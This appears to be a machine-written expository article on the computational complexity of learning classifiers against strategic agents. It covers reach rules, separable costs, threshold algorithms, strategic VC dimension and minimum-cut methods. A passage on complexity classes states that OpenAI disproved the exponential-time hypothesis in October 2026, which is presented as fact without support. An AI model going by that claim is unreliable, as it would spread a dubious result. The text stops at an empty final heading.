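# When Learning a Classifier Against Strategic Agents Is Computationally Feasible

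## The classification game and the computations it requires

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning theory that studies classifiers whose subjects can react to them. A lender or a university trains a rule to accept or reject applicants, and applicants who know the rule change whatever they can easily change to get accepted. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. In its opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. But books are cheap, and once parents learn that the school counts them, they can buy books that nobody will read.

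How much computation it takes to find the most accurate rule is a separate question from how accurate a rule can stay under this pressure. Depending on small changes in how the game is set up, the task ranges from trying a short list of cutoffs to solving problems for which nobody knows a feasible method.

### The game and the reach rule

A designer wants to predict a label h(x), either +1 or −1, for agents with true features x, drawn from a population X according to a distribution D. The designer publishes a classifier f. Each agent then presents features y, possibly different from x, at a cost c(x, y). The agent picks the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), and this choice is called the agent's best response, Δ(x). The designer's payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), so the classifier receives the altered features but has to predict the label of the original ones. For example, buying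 books may change a student's features without making them a better student.

The designer commits to f before the agents move, so this is a Stackelberg game. Agents know both f and c. Hardt and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that secrets about a classifier tend to leak and that regulation sometimes requires openness. The model also treats every change an agent makes as gaming. Podimata's (2025) survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, distinguishes this model from those in which some features are causal, so that an applicant who studies harder becomes a better candidate.

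When staying put costs nothing, an agent whom f already accepts gets +1 by staying, and no move improves on that. An agent whom f rejects gets −1 by staying and 1 − c(x, y) by moving to an accepted point y, so moving is better when c(x, y) < 2. The agent therefore moves to the accepted point with the lowest cost if that cost is below 2. At a cost of exactly 2 the agent is indifferent, and Hardt and colleagues assume that it stays. The agent's reach is the set of points y with c(x, y) < 2. After everyone has responded, f accepts an agent exactly when the agent's reach contains a point that f accepts.

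The number 2 is the gap between the labels −1 and +1. Many later papers use labels 0 and 1, or give the agent a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, which makes the budget 1. Halving all the costs in the first convention gives the second. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) lets each agent have its own preference value r, the reward for the positive label. An agent with r = 3 will accept a cost of up to 3 to get the positive label, and an agent with r = −3 will accept a cost of up to 3 to avoid it. For example, some workers without paid leave preferred not to qualify for a COVID-19 test.

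The designer can counter gaming by raising the threshold. Suppose a single test score is spread evenly between 0 and 10, an agent is qualified at 6 or above, and each extra point costs 1 to fake. Labels are −1 and +1, so the budget is 2. If the designer sets the threshold at 6, everyone with a true score above 4 is accepted, including the unqualified fifth of the population between 4 and 6, so accuracy is 80%. If the designer raises the threshold by the budget, to 8, agents above 6 can reach it and agents below 6 cannot, so accuracy is 100%. (An agent at exactly 6 would stay put and be wrongly rejected, but a single score has probability zero.) If the labels were 0 and 1, with the same costs, the right threshold would be 7. The designer's payoff does not include the cost to agents between 6 and 8, who are qualified but must now raise their scores to be accepted.

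### Optimal among which classifiers

The strategic optimum is the highest accuracy that any permitted classifier achieves once agents have best-responded. Papers differ on which classifiers they permit. Hardt and colleagues allow any function from X to the two labels. Sundaram and colleagues compare the designer's classifier with the best one in a fixed family, such as all linear classifiers, and Podimata's survey adopts the same benchmark for the whole field.

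The gap between the two benchmarks can be large. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, give an example with scores spread evenly between 0 and 2, qualification at 1.9, a cost equal to the distance moved and a budget of 1. The designer would like a threshold of 2.9, but scores stop at 2, so the best available threshold is 2. Agents above 1 can reach it, including the unqualified ones between 1 and 1.9, so accuracy is 0.55. A designer free to use any function could reject everyone and achieve an accuracy of 0.95, because only one agent in twenty is qualified.

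| Work | Agent's reward | Budget | What the designer competes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | +1 or −1 | 2 | Any function on X |
| Sundaram and colleagues | r or 0 | The size of r | Best classifier in a fixed family |
| Podimata | 1 or 0 | 1 | Best rule in a fixed family |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1 or 0 | 1 if f is public | Best choice of what to reveal about a fixed f |

A hardness result for one benchmark does not imply hardness for the other, because restricting the family leaves fewer candidates to search but can remove the one that was easy to find.

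### Three computations

"Hard" in this literature may describe any of three different tasks.

One computation is the agent's search for a best response. If X is a short list, the agent can check each entry. If X consists of all combinations of n yes-or-no features, it has 2ⁿ entries, and the agent needs a faster method. For a linear classifier and straight-line distance, a formula gives the nearest accepted point. For an irregular classifier, there may be no comparably quick method. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) points out that the condition for acceptance has the form "there exists a point within reach that f accepts", and that checking it may mean searching an infinite set with no evident procedure.

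The designer must also choose a classifier, which is purely an optimisation problem when the population, the true labels and the costs are all known. A population of 30 points has 2³⁰ possible classifiers, about a billion. The designer cannot decide on each point separately, because accepting a point also means accepting every agent who can reach it.

Finally, a designer may know the costs but see only a sample of agents with their true features and labels. The usual method in machine learning is empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample. Strategic empirical risk minimisation, or strategic ERM, counts the errors after each agent in the sample has best-responded to the candidate classifier. The training data are unmanipulated because agents start to manipulate only when the designer deploys the classifier.

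To score a candidate classifier, the designer must work out how agents respond to it, so a best response that is hard to compute makes the designer's task harder too. It also makes it doubtful that real agents play their best response. Even when the best response is easy to compute, the designer's search for a good classifier may still be hard.

### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Theorists use this as the working definition of "feasible". The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and the class NP contains those for which such an algorithm can check a proposed solution. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the example of a Sudoku grid, which takes seconds to check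 and much longer to fill in.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all groups of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, meaning that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Computer scientists prove such equivalences with reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B quickly translates every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If A is known to be hard, B must be at least as hard, since anyone who could solve B could solve A by translating first. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it.

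An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question is still open as of December 2026. NP-hardness alone does not imply that a problem takes exponential time. That inference relies on a stronger conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI proved false in October 2026, according to the same blog's index, Computational Complexity (2026). NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, so many instances, including those a particular designer meets, may be easy.

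Hardt and colleagues prove that the designer's problem is NP-hard even when every label is known and costs behave like ordinary distances, so the difficulty does not come from a lack of data. Even getting within 1/|X|^η of the strategic optimum is NP-hard for any constant η > 0. They also show that the difficulty disappears for separable costs, in which the starting point and the end point contribute separately. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a comparable assumption, even a local optimum cannot in general be found in polynomial time.

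### How many examples, and how much work

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory measures how many examples a learner needs, not how many computational steps it takes. The learner draws a sample and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a classifier whose error exceeds a target by no more than ε. In the realizable case, some classifier in the family makes no errors, so the target is zero. The agnostic case drops this assumption, and the target is the lowest error in the family. The strategic versions of both definitions count errors after agents respond.

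The number of examples needed depends on the family's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points on which its classifiers can produce every possible pattern of labels. Upward thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, because no threshold accepts the lower of two points and rejects the higher. A family is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and agnostic learning then takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

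Sundaram and colleagues extend this idea to strategic agents by considering the labels assigned after manipulation. Each agent has features and a preference value, and each classifier in the family gives n agents a pattern of labels once they have responded to it. The strategic VC dimension is the largest n for which some set of n agents can receive all 2ⁿ patterns. The same order of examples suffices for strategic ERM, with this dimension in place of d.

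Manipulation can raise the VC dimension from 1 to infinity. Filmus and colleagues build a family on the real line in which each classifier accepts a few isolated points and no two classifiers share one, so the ordinary VC dimension is 1. In a version for three agents, the classifier for agents 1 and 3 accepts only the points 1.101 and 3.101, where the digits after the decimal point encode which agents it is for. If the agents start at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓ and can each move by up to ⅓, agent 1 can reach 1.101 and agent 3 can reach 3.101, but agent 2 can reach no accepted point. The other classifiers produce the other seven patterns in the same way, so the strategic VC dimension is at least 3. A fuller construction makes it infinite for every radius of movement, and then no number of examples is enough. This can happen only if there is no limit on how many places an agent can move to. *Learnability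 Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) treats agents who can each move to at most k places, and there the number of examples grows only with d log k, where d is the ordinary VC dimension.

Sundaram and colleagues find that linear classifiers on d features have a strategic VC dimension of d + 1, the same as their ordinary VC dimension, when all agents share a cost that is a norm of the displacement. Strategic behavior therefore doesn't increase the sample bound. With ten features and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives (11 + 3)/0.0025 = 5,600 examples, times a constant. But they also prove that strategic ERM for these classifiers is NP-hard when preference values are arbitrary, even in the realizable case.

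The two results are compatible because the sample bound applies to whichever classifier makes the fewest errors but doesn't provide a way to find it. By a standard lemma, a family of classifiers with VC dimension 11 can label 5,600 points in at most about 10³⁴ ways. That is a tiny fraction of the 2⁵⁶⁰⁰ conceivable labelings, which is why the sample is enough to determine a good classifier, but it is still far too many to try. Improving a classifier through small adjustments is also difficult, because a slight tilt can switch the responses of many sample points at once. Podimata describes a smoothed version of strategic ERM, due to Levanon and Rosenfeld, that avoids these abrupt changes and does well in experiments but has no theoretical guarantee.

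The NP-hardness result applies to strategic ERM, and Sundaram and colleagues leave open whether some other algorithm could learn the same classifiers in polynomial time. They also describe the opposite mismatch, in which the designer can fit the sample quickly but has no guarantee that the fit will hold for other agents. This happens when each agent has its own cost function and wants the label opposite to its true one. Strategic ERM for linear classifiers then runs in polynomial time, but the strategic VC dimension is infinite.

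### Counting calls to an oracle

Some results use a third measure of difficulty, called oracle complexity. An oracle is a subroutine whose inner workings are left unspecified, and the oracle complexity of a task is the number of oracle calls it requires. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it makes only polynomially many calls.

Cohen and colleagues use this measure for agents who know only that the designer has picked one of n classifiers, with some probability for each. Their oracle takes an agent and a list of classifiers, each marked pass or fail, and returns the lowest-cost features that produce those results. Calling it for every subset of classifiers would solve the agent's problem in 2ⁿ calls. They prove that little improvement is possible in general, because any algorithm that finds the best response with probability 2/3 needs on the order of 2ⁿ/√n calls, even with two features and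 an ordinary distance as the cost. In the hard instances, exactly one set of n/2 classifiers is worth passing, and a call about any other set gives almost no information about which set it is. There are 184,756 candidate sets with 20 classifiers and about 138 billion with 40.

This lower bound comes from a counting argument and would hold even if P equaled NP, in which case NP-hardness results would no longer be evidence that a problem is intractable. However, it applies only to algorithms that get their information through this particular oracle. An agent who could read the classifiers' formulas might find a shortcut that the bound does not rule out. Similarly, an oracle-efficient algorithm is not necessarily fast, because its running time depends on how long each oracle call takes. When the manipulation cost is straight-line distance, finding the lowest-cost point that passes several linear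 classifiers is routine. For classifiers with irregular boundaries, a single call may require solving a problem as hard as the original one.

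## Separable costs, where one threshold is enough

The designer's problem is NP-hard for costs that behave like distances, but easy when the cost of a move is the difference in price between two sets of features. In the school example, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. More generally, if g(x) is the price of features x, an agent who moves from x to y pays max(0, g(y) − g(x)), so moving to features with a lower price is free.

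Hardt and colleagues use a slightly broader definition. A cost function is separable if it has the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c2(y) − c1(x)),

where c1 and c2 each assign a number to every feature vector. They also require every value of c1 to be a value of c2, so that each agent has some free move. Sundaram and colleagues make the more natural assumption that staying put is free, which means that c2(x) ≤ c1(x) for every x. The main argument works under either condition.

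The simplest case is a linear cost, in which each feature has a fixed cost per unit. The agent's total cost is the sum over its changes, counting decreases as negative, or zero if that sum is negative. Suppose a homework point costs 0.1 to fake and an exam point costs 0.3. A student who adds 20 homework points then incurs a cost of 2. Because a decrease in one feature offsets an increase in another, a student who gives up 3 exam points can add 9 homework points at no cost. Hardt and colleagues leave out this offset when they describe linear costs as letting agents raise each feature at a fixed cost per unit and lower it at no cost.

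Sundaram and colleagues consider separability unrealistic for a related reason. If staying put has zero cost, then for any two points x and z, moving from x to z or from z to x must also have zero cost. (The quantities c2(z) − c1(x) and c2(x) − c1(z) add up to at most zero, so they cannot both be positive.) Their example is a student with 80 in math and 95 in literature who would like to appear to have the reverse. In reality, the switch would take work in either direction. Under a separable cost, at least one direction has zero cost, and under a linear cost with equal weights on the two scores, both do. Straight-line distance gives both moves a positive cost, so it is not separable.

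### Replacing any classifier with a threshold

Take any classifier f, however irregular, and let s be the lowest value of c2 among the points that f accepts. With labels −1 and +1, an agent gets in if it can move to some accepted point y at a cost below 2, which means that c2(y) − c1(x) < 2. The accepted point with the lowest c2 is the cheapest destination for every agent, wherever the agent starts. After gaming, f therefore accepts exactly the agents with

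c1(x) > s − 2.

Let f′ be the classifier that accepts every point y with c2(y) ≥ s. The lowest c2 among its accepted points is again s, so it accepts the same agents after gaming as f does. (If f accepts no points, the threshold s is infinite.) The designer can therefore search for a single number, s, instead of searching over all classifiers.

Suppose f accepts only students with exactly 90 in homework and 70 in the exam. At the prices above, that profile has a c2 of 9 + 21 = 30. A student with 60 and 75 has a c2 of 28.5 and can copy the profile at a cost of 1.5. If the designer instead accepts everyone with a c2 of at least 30, the same student can get in by adding 5 exam points, which also costs 1.5.

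The argument works because the same accepted point has the lowest cost for every agent. When cost is an ordinary distance, the nearest accepted point depends on where an agent starts, so the designer has to consider the whole shape of the accepted region.

### Finding the threshold from a sample

Hardt and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for a designer who knows the costs but has only a sample of m agents.

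1. For each agent in the sample, find the highest threshold it can still meet, which is the largest value of c2 within its budget.
2. Add an infinite threshold to this list, for the option of rejecting everyone.
3. For each threshold s on the list, count the errors on the sample if the designer accepts the agents with c1(x) > s − 2.
4. Publish the threshold with the fewest errors.

The number of errors changes only when the threshold passes the limit of some agent in the sample, so at most m + 1 thresholds need checking. Counting errors from scratch for each threshold takes about m² steps in total, and sorting the agents first reduces this to about m log m.

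With probability at least 1 − δ, the published threshold comes within ε of the strategic optimum, provided that

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

For ε = δ = 0.05, this requires about 1.75 million examples. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features or on the rule that determines the true labels, which can be any function.

A second version of the guarantee covers designers who use one data set for many purposes. A school might collect data to predict academic success and later use it to recruit basketball players. If it trains enough classifiers on the same sample, one will probably fit badly by chance. To guarantee good results for every target in a family H at once, the sample must also be large enough that classifiers in H cannot fit random labels well. The Rademacher complexity of H measures how well they can, and Hardt and colleagues add it to the left side of the inequality.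 This term is small for large samples if H has a finite VC dimension, even if no fast algorithm can learn H.

The running time depends on how hard it is to find the largest value of c2 that stays within a given limit. This is easy if the features vary continuously or X is a short list. But if all features are yes-or-no and c2(y) is the sum of fixed weights for the features present, it is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Hardt and colleagues assume that the designer has enough access to c2 to carry out this step, so the algorithm is efficient only when that assumption holds.

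### How gaming lowers the benchmark

Suppose five agents have scores 1 to 5 and true labels −, −, +, −, +, in that order. The cost is max(0, y − x), so each extra point costs 1 and lowering a score is free. The budget is again 2 and indifferent agents stay put, so each agent can raise its score by one point.

| Published threshold | True scores accepted after gaming | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
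| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 2 |
| Infinite | None | 2 |

The best threshold is 4, which accepts everyone above 2 and makes one error, on the agent with score 4. No other classifier does better, by the replacement argument. If agents could not change their scores, the designer could accept only the agents at 3 and 5 and make no errors. This is impossible when they can, because an agent at 4 can move to any score that an agent at 3 can, for no more money.

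(The example also shows that ties matter. Hardt and colleagues assume that no cost is exactly 2, so the printed version of their algorithm treats agents at the limit as accepted. Applied here, it would choose threshold 5, expecting one error and making two.)

This explains why the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues is efficient even for concept classes that are computationally hard to learn. They call this surprising, and one would expect gaming to make the designer's task harder. *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2026) shows that, if certain other problems are hard, finding the best linear classifier takes time exponential in the number of features when no linear classifier is close to perfect, even without gaming. Under a separable cost, the designer doesn't have to find that classifier, because the algorithm only has to match the best accuracy possible under gaming.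 Every classifier then amounts to a cutoff on c1, so the best cutoff is good enough. Hardt and colleagues write that the agents' changes "smooth out" any intractability.

Gaming can lower the benchmark considerably. Suppose scores run from 1 to 100, with the same cost, and agents with odd scores are qualified. A classifier could judge every agent correctly if none of them gamed it, but with gaming no classifier judges more than half correctly. The algorithm still finds an optimal classifier quickly, but that classifier is no more accurate than rejecting everyone.

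The value of the algorithm's efficiency therefore depends on how closely the true labels follow a cutoff on c1. If qualified agents have high values of c1 and unqualified agents have low ones, the designer can raise the threshold to compensate for gaming and lose little or no accuracy, as long as some feature vectors have a c2 high enough for the raised threshold. The designer can check how much accuracy is lost by comparing the algorithm's error on the sample with that of an ordinary classifier on unmanipulated data. In an experiment on review spam, Hardt and colleagues found that their threshold beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming, so the threshold can be worth using even when gaming lowers the best achievable accuracy.

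With a linear cost, the published rule also weights each feature by how much it costs to fake, not by how well it predicts the label. A feature that agents can change for free gets no weight, however informative it is, while one that is expensive to fake gets a large weight even if it is irrelevant. The designer can't fix this by publishing a different classifier, since every classifier produces a cutoff on the same weighted total.

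The costs that the designer's payoff leaves out can also fall on qualified agents while unqualified agents avoid them. In the five-agent example, the qualified agent at 3 must incur a cost of 1 to be accepted, while the unqualified agent at 4 is accepted at no cost. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) reviews two earlier studies of how such effects differ between groups. Milli and colleagues found that making a classifier more robust to gaming widens the gap in costs between qualified members of two groups. Hu and colleagues found that the most accurate classifier can wrongly accept members of an advantaged group and wrongly reject members of a disadvantaged one.

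For example, suppose that everyone with a true score above 6 is qualified, and that an extra point costs 1 in one group and 2 in the other. With a budget of 2, members of the first group can add almost two points and members of the second almost one. A threshold of 8 classifies the first group correctly but rejects qualified members of the second with true scores between 6 and 7. A threshold of 7 classifies the second group correctly but accepts unqualified members of the first with true scores between 5 and 6.

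### The strategic VC dimension

Sundaram and colleagues extend the sample bound to agents who may want either label. They prove that under a separable cost, the strategic VC dimension of any family of classifiers is at most 2 if no agent is indifferent between the labels.

The proof relies on the agents' reaches being nested. An agent at x with preference value r can reach the points y with c2(y) ≤ c1(x) + |r|, so of any two agents, one can reach every point the other can. If both want the positive label, a classifier that accepts a point within the smaller reach also accepts a point within the larger one, so it can't accept the agent with the smaller reach and reject the other. Two agents who both want the negative label also can't receive one of the four patterns of labels. Among any three agents, at least two want the same label, so no three agents can receive all eight patterns. If everyone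 wants the positive label, the dimension is at most 1.

Sundaram and colleagues add that linear classifiers attain the bound of 2. But when two agents want opposite labels, nesting also prevents a classifier from giving both the label they don't want. It would have to reject every point within reach of the agent who wants to be accepted and accept every point within reach of the agent who wants to be rejected. This is impossible because some points are within reach of both, so the dimension is at most 1 in this case as well. Reducing the dimension from 2 to 1 has little practical effect. For ε = δ = 0.05, the general formula gives (2 + 3)/0.0025 = 2,000 examples with a dimension of 2 and 1,600 with a dimension of 1, each multiplied by a constant. Loose constants account for most of the 1.75 million examples in the explicit bound.

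The condition that every agent has a strict preference is essential. An agent with r = 0 gains nothing from moving, so the classifier receives its true features. If such agents are possible, the strategic VC dimension is at least as large as the ordinary one, which may be infinite. In the five-agent example, if all five were indifferent, the designer could accept only 3 and 5 and classify everyone correctly. The benchmark would return to its original level, and reaching it would be as hard as it was originally.

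### Several separable costs at once

Agents may have more than one way to change their features. A firm that wants a better credit rating might rearrange its accounts itself or hire a consultant at a different cost. Suppose there are k ways, each with a separable cost b(x, y) = max(0, b2(y) − b1(x)), and an agent makes the whole move in whichever way costs least. The overall cost is then the minimum of k separable costs.

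The replacement argument now gives k thresholds, one for each cost b. Let s_b be the lowest value of b2 among the points that f accepts. An agent with original features x is accepted exactly when moving to an accepted point costs less than 2 under at least one b, which means b1(x) > s_b − 2 for that b. The designer can replace f with a classifier that accepts final features y when b2(y) ≥ s_b for every b. For linear costs, the accepted region is an intersection of k half-spaces.

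Hardt and colleagues' second algorithm tries every combination of k thresholds, with m + 1 candidates for each, so its running time is of order m^k. The sample bound is almost the same as before, with k ln(m + 1) in place of ln(m + 1). For k = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 3.5 million examples, so the algorithm tries about 12 trillion combinations.

The algorithm as printed counts an agent as accepted only if it meets the condition for all k costs, whereas the proof requires it to meet only one. The formula is also wrong for some combinations of thresholds. Suppose b2(y) = y for one cost and b2(y) = 2y for another, and the designer sets thresholds of 1 and 10. Only points with y ≥ 5 pass both, so the first threshold is effectively 5, and a designer who counts errors as if it were 1 will greatly overestimate how many agents are accepted. The designer should therefore work out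 how agents respond to the region actually published.

Any cost function on a finite population can be written as the minimum of k separable costs if k is large enough. Hardt and colleagues use one function for each pair of points (w, z). It equals the true cost c(w, z) for the move from w to z and adds a large penalty for starting or ending anywhere else. For any move, that move's own function has the lowest value, so the minimum equals the true cost. This takes |X|² functions, or 900 for a population of 30. One function for each starting point is enough, which reduces the number to 30, but the algorithm would still have to try (m + 1)³⁰ combinations. So k measures how far a cost function is from being separable, and the algorithm is not practical for every cost function. In the reduction from 3SAT that proves the general problem NP-hard, k grows in proportion to the population.

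If the cost is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, the designer can approximate it with fewer functions. An ε-net is a set S of points such that every point in X is within ε of some point in S. Suppose the agent goes from x to y through two net points, first w and then z. This detour never costs less than the direct move, and it costs at most 4ε more if w is within ε of x and z is within ε of y. For fixed w and z, the cost of the detour is the sum of a part that depends on x and a part that depends on y, so it is separable. The minimum over all pairs of net points is therefore within 4ε of the true cost, and k is at most |S|², regardless of how many points X contains.

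The number of functions, k, can still be large. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and the cost is the distance between them. A net with ε = 0.5 needs only ten points, but the error in the cost can be as large as 2, the agent's whole budget. With ε = 0.05, the error is at most 0.2, but the net has 100 points and k is 10,000. Going through a single net point reduces the error to 0.1 and k to 100, but 100 functions is still far too many for an algorithm that takes m^k steps. A small error in the cost can also cause a large error in accuracy if many agents face a cost close to their budget.

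Diana and colleagues consider a population of G groups, each with its own separable cost. Their designer wants to minimise the highest error rate of any group. Again the designer needs one threshold for each cost function and tries all combinations, which takes time of order n^G for a sample of n agents. Diana and colleagues explicitly assume that a single point can be the best choice on all G scales at once, so that the thresholds don't interfere with one another. Their main example is a set of groups that differ only in their cost per unit. All G thresholds then apply to the same scale and only the strictest one matters, so the designer has just one number to choose.

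### Whether the exponent is necessary

Hardt and colleagues ask whether the running time has to grow as m^k. They suspect that their problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in k, meaning that no algorithm solves it in time F(k)·n^a, where F can be any function but the exponent a doesn't depend on k. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, 2^k·n² is about a billion, while n^k is 10³⁰. No later paper on strategic classification appears to settle the question, but results from computational geometry settle it for the exact optimum.

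Each agent x corresponds to a point in k dimensions whose coordinates are the values b1(x), one for each cost b. The designer rejects an agent after gaming only if b1(x) ≤ s_b − 2 for every b. The rejected agents are therefore those inside a box that extends from the bottom of each scale up to a limit the designer sets. The most accurate classifier is the one whose box has the largest surplus of unqualified over qualified agents.

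In *Hardness of discrepancy computation and epsilon-net verification in high dimension*, Giannopoulos, Knauer and colleagues (2011) study the same problem with blue and red points and prove that it is W[1]-hard in the number of dimensions. A fixed-parameter algorithm for it would therefore yield one for finding a group of q mutual friends in a network, with q as the parameter, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

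The reduction assigns two separate dimensions to each place in the group. In each pair of dimensions, n blue points represent the n people who could fill that place, and red points between them ensure that a box gains nothing by including more than one. Further red points cancel the gain from choosing two people who are not friends. A large cluster of blue points at the origin forces the best box to include that corner, so the hard instances have the same form as the designer's problem.

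These instances can all arise from separable costs. The designer must be able to set the k thresholds independently, and a few extra feature vectors make this possible. For each cost and each level, the construction adds one vector that has that level on that cost's scale and is prohibitively expensive on all the others. The designer can then publish one such vector for each cost. It follows, as Hardt and colleagues suspected, that finding the exact strategic optimum is not fixed-parameter tractable in k unless all W[1] problems are.

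Assuming the exponential-time hypothesis, Giannopoulos and colleagues also derive a stronger result, that the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. The proof of W[1]-hardness doesn't use that assumption.

But the exponent can be halved. *Tight Hardness Results for Maximum Weight Rectangles* (Backurs, Dikkala and Tzamos, 2016) describes an algorithm by Timothy Chan that takes N weighted boxes in d dimensions and finds the point where the total weight of the overlapping boxes is greatest, in about N^(d/2) steps. The combinations of thresholds that keep a given agent out form a box, so when the thresholds are independent, the designer can use this algorithm to find the best combination in about m^(k/2) steps. With 1,000 agents and four costs, that is a million steps instead of a trillion. The paper also proves a lower bound for finding the best box when both ends of each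 side are free, which amounts to two thresholds per dimension. The bound implies that k/2 is essentially the best possible exponent, unless the heaviest clique in a weighted graph can be found much faster than with any known method.

These limits apply to finding the exact optimum. A designer who accepts a result within a fixed ε of it needs a sample whose size depends on k, ε and δ but not on the size of the population, so the number of combinations doesn't grow with the population either. In theory, the exponent is an obstacle only when ε has to shrink as the population grows, as in the NP-hardness result. In practice, it can be an obstacle even when ε is fixed. With five costs and ε = δ = 0.05, the sample bound requires about 9 million examples, and the number of combinations exceeds 10³⁴.

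## Finite populations, from minimum cuts to NP-hardness

Under a separable cost, the designer only has to choose a threshold, but other costs require deciding which points to accept. When the population is finite and the designer knows every label, a graph of who can reach whom contains all the relevant information. A standard network algorithm finds the best classifier for some of these graphs, but the problem is NP-hard in general.

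### The reach graph

The agents' possible moves form a graph, with a dot for each point in X and an arrow from x to y whenever an agent at x would move to y to be labeled +1 instead of −1. The change in label is worth 2 to the agent, so there is an arrow when c(x, y) < 2. Every point also has an arrow to itself, because staying put costs nothing. Zhang and Conitzer point out in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (2021) that the exact costs no longer matter, because with two labels a move is either worth its cost or not. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) uses the same model under the name "manipulation graph".

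Suppose the designer publishes a classifier that accepts a set A of points. After agents game it, the classifier accepts the set S of agents who have an arrow to some point in A. Compared with rejecting everyone, the designer gains a correct decision for each qualified agent in S and loses one for each unqualified agent in S. The best classifier therefore maximizes the surplus of qualified over unqualified agents in S. This is difficult because only some sets S can result from a published A. If every set were possible, the designer would choose exactly the qualified agents.

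### Transitive reach and minimum cuts

Reach is transitive if an agent who can move to y can also move to every point reachable from y. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies a natural case, in which applicants leave out unfavorable information. Many applicants to US colleges take two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better score. The college can't tell them apart from applicants who took a single test. Reach is transitive here because leaving out one item and then another is the same as leaving out both at once.

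Call a set of agents closed if nobody outside it can reach a point inside it. When reach is transitive, the closed sets are exactly the sets of agents that can end up accepted. Let S be the set of agents who can reach a point in A, the set of points the designer accepts. If an agent x can reach some y in S, then y can reach a point in A, and by transitivity so can x. So x is in S, which makes S closed. Conversely, if S is closed, the designer can publish a classifier that accepts exactly the points in S. Everyone in S is then accepted without moving, and nobody else can reach an accepted point.

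The designer therefore needs the closed set with the largest surplus. Operations researchers call this the maximum-weight closure problem and use it to plan open-pit mines, where digging out a block of ore means first removing the blocks above it. A minimum cut solves it. Krishnaswamy and colleagues build a network of pipes with a source s, a sink t and a node for each point in X:

- For each unqualified agent, a pipe runs from s to the agent's node, with a capacity equal to the agent's weight in the population.
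- For each qualified agent, a pipe with the same kind of capacity runs from the agent's node to t.
- For each arrow from x to y in the reach graph, a pipe of unlimited capacity runs from x to y.

A cut splits the nodes into a side containing s and a side containing t. Its capacity is the total capacity of the pipes that run from the s side to the t side. The designer rejects the agents on the s side and accepts those on the t side. The cut then crosses the pipe of every unqualified agent the designer accepts and every qualified agent the designer rejects, so its capacity is the total weight of the errors. If a rejected agent could reach an accepted point, the cut would also cross a pipe of unlimited capacity. The cuts of finite capacity therefore correspond to the closed sets, and the cut with the lowest capacity gives the best classifier. Standard algorithms find this cut in polynomial time.

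Suppose a college lets applicants withhold either test score or both, and has the following 20 applicants.

| Scores | Applicants | Qualified | Can pass for |
|---|---|---|---|
| High SAT, low ACT | 2 | No | All the others |
| High SAT only | 5 | Yes | No scores |
| Low ACT only | 9 | No | No scores |
| No scores | 4 | Yes | Nobody else |

The top group can pass for the second, and the second can pass for the last, so these three form a chain. Of the 16 possible sets of groups, only six are closed. If the college accepts applicants without scores, everyone gets in and the college makes 11 errors. If it rejects everyone, it makes 9. The best closed set is the two groups with a high SAT score. If the college accepts only these groups, it wrongly accepts 2 applicants and wrongly rejects 4, for 6 errors.

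The maximum flow from s to t proves that no classifier does better. Two units can flow through the top group and the second group, and four through the low-ACT group and the group without scores. Each unit pairs an unqualified applicant with a qualified applicant they can pass for. No classifier can be right about both members of such a pair, and the six pairs don't overlap, so every classifier makes at least 6 errors. The max-flow min-cut theorem guarantees that a flow can always prove the best classifier optimal in this way.

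The running time is polynomial in the number of points, which can be much larger than the number of features. An applicant with 30 optional items can present about a billion profiles. Krishnaswamy and colleagues therefore also build the network from a sample, so the running time depends on the sample size. But they warn that the resulting classifier can overfit and leaves some new applicants undecided.

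The number of examples needed depends on the reach graph. Let w be the size of the largest set of points in which no point can reach another. Zhang and Conitzer prove that, when reach is transitive, a sample of order (w + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough, with no restriction on the family of classifiers. In the college example w is 2, because the high-SAT and low-ACT groups can't pass for each other. But if applicants can only withhold features, no complete profile can pass for a different one, so w is at least the number of possible complete profiles. This fits what Krishnaswamy and colleagues found on real data sets, where the minimum cut did well with a few discrete features, but a version of logistic regression that never rewards withholding did best with many features.

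### Truthful classifiers

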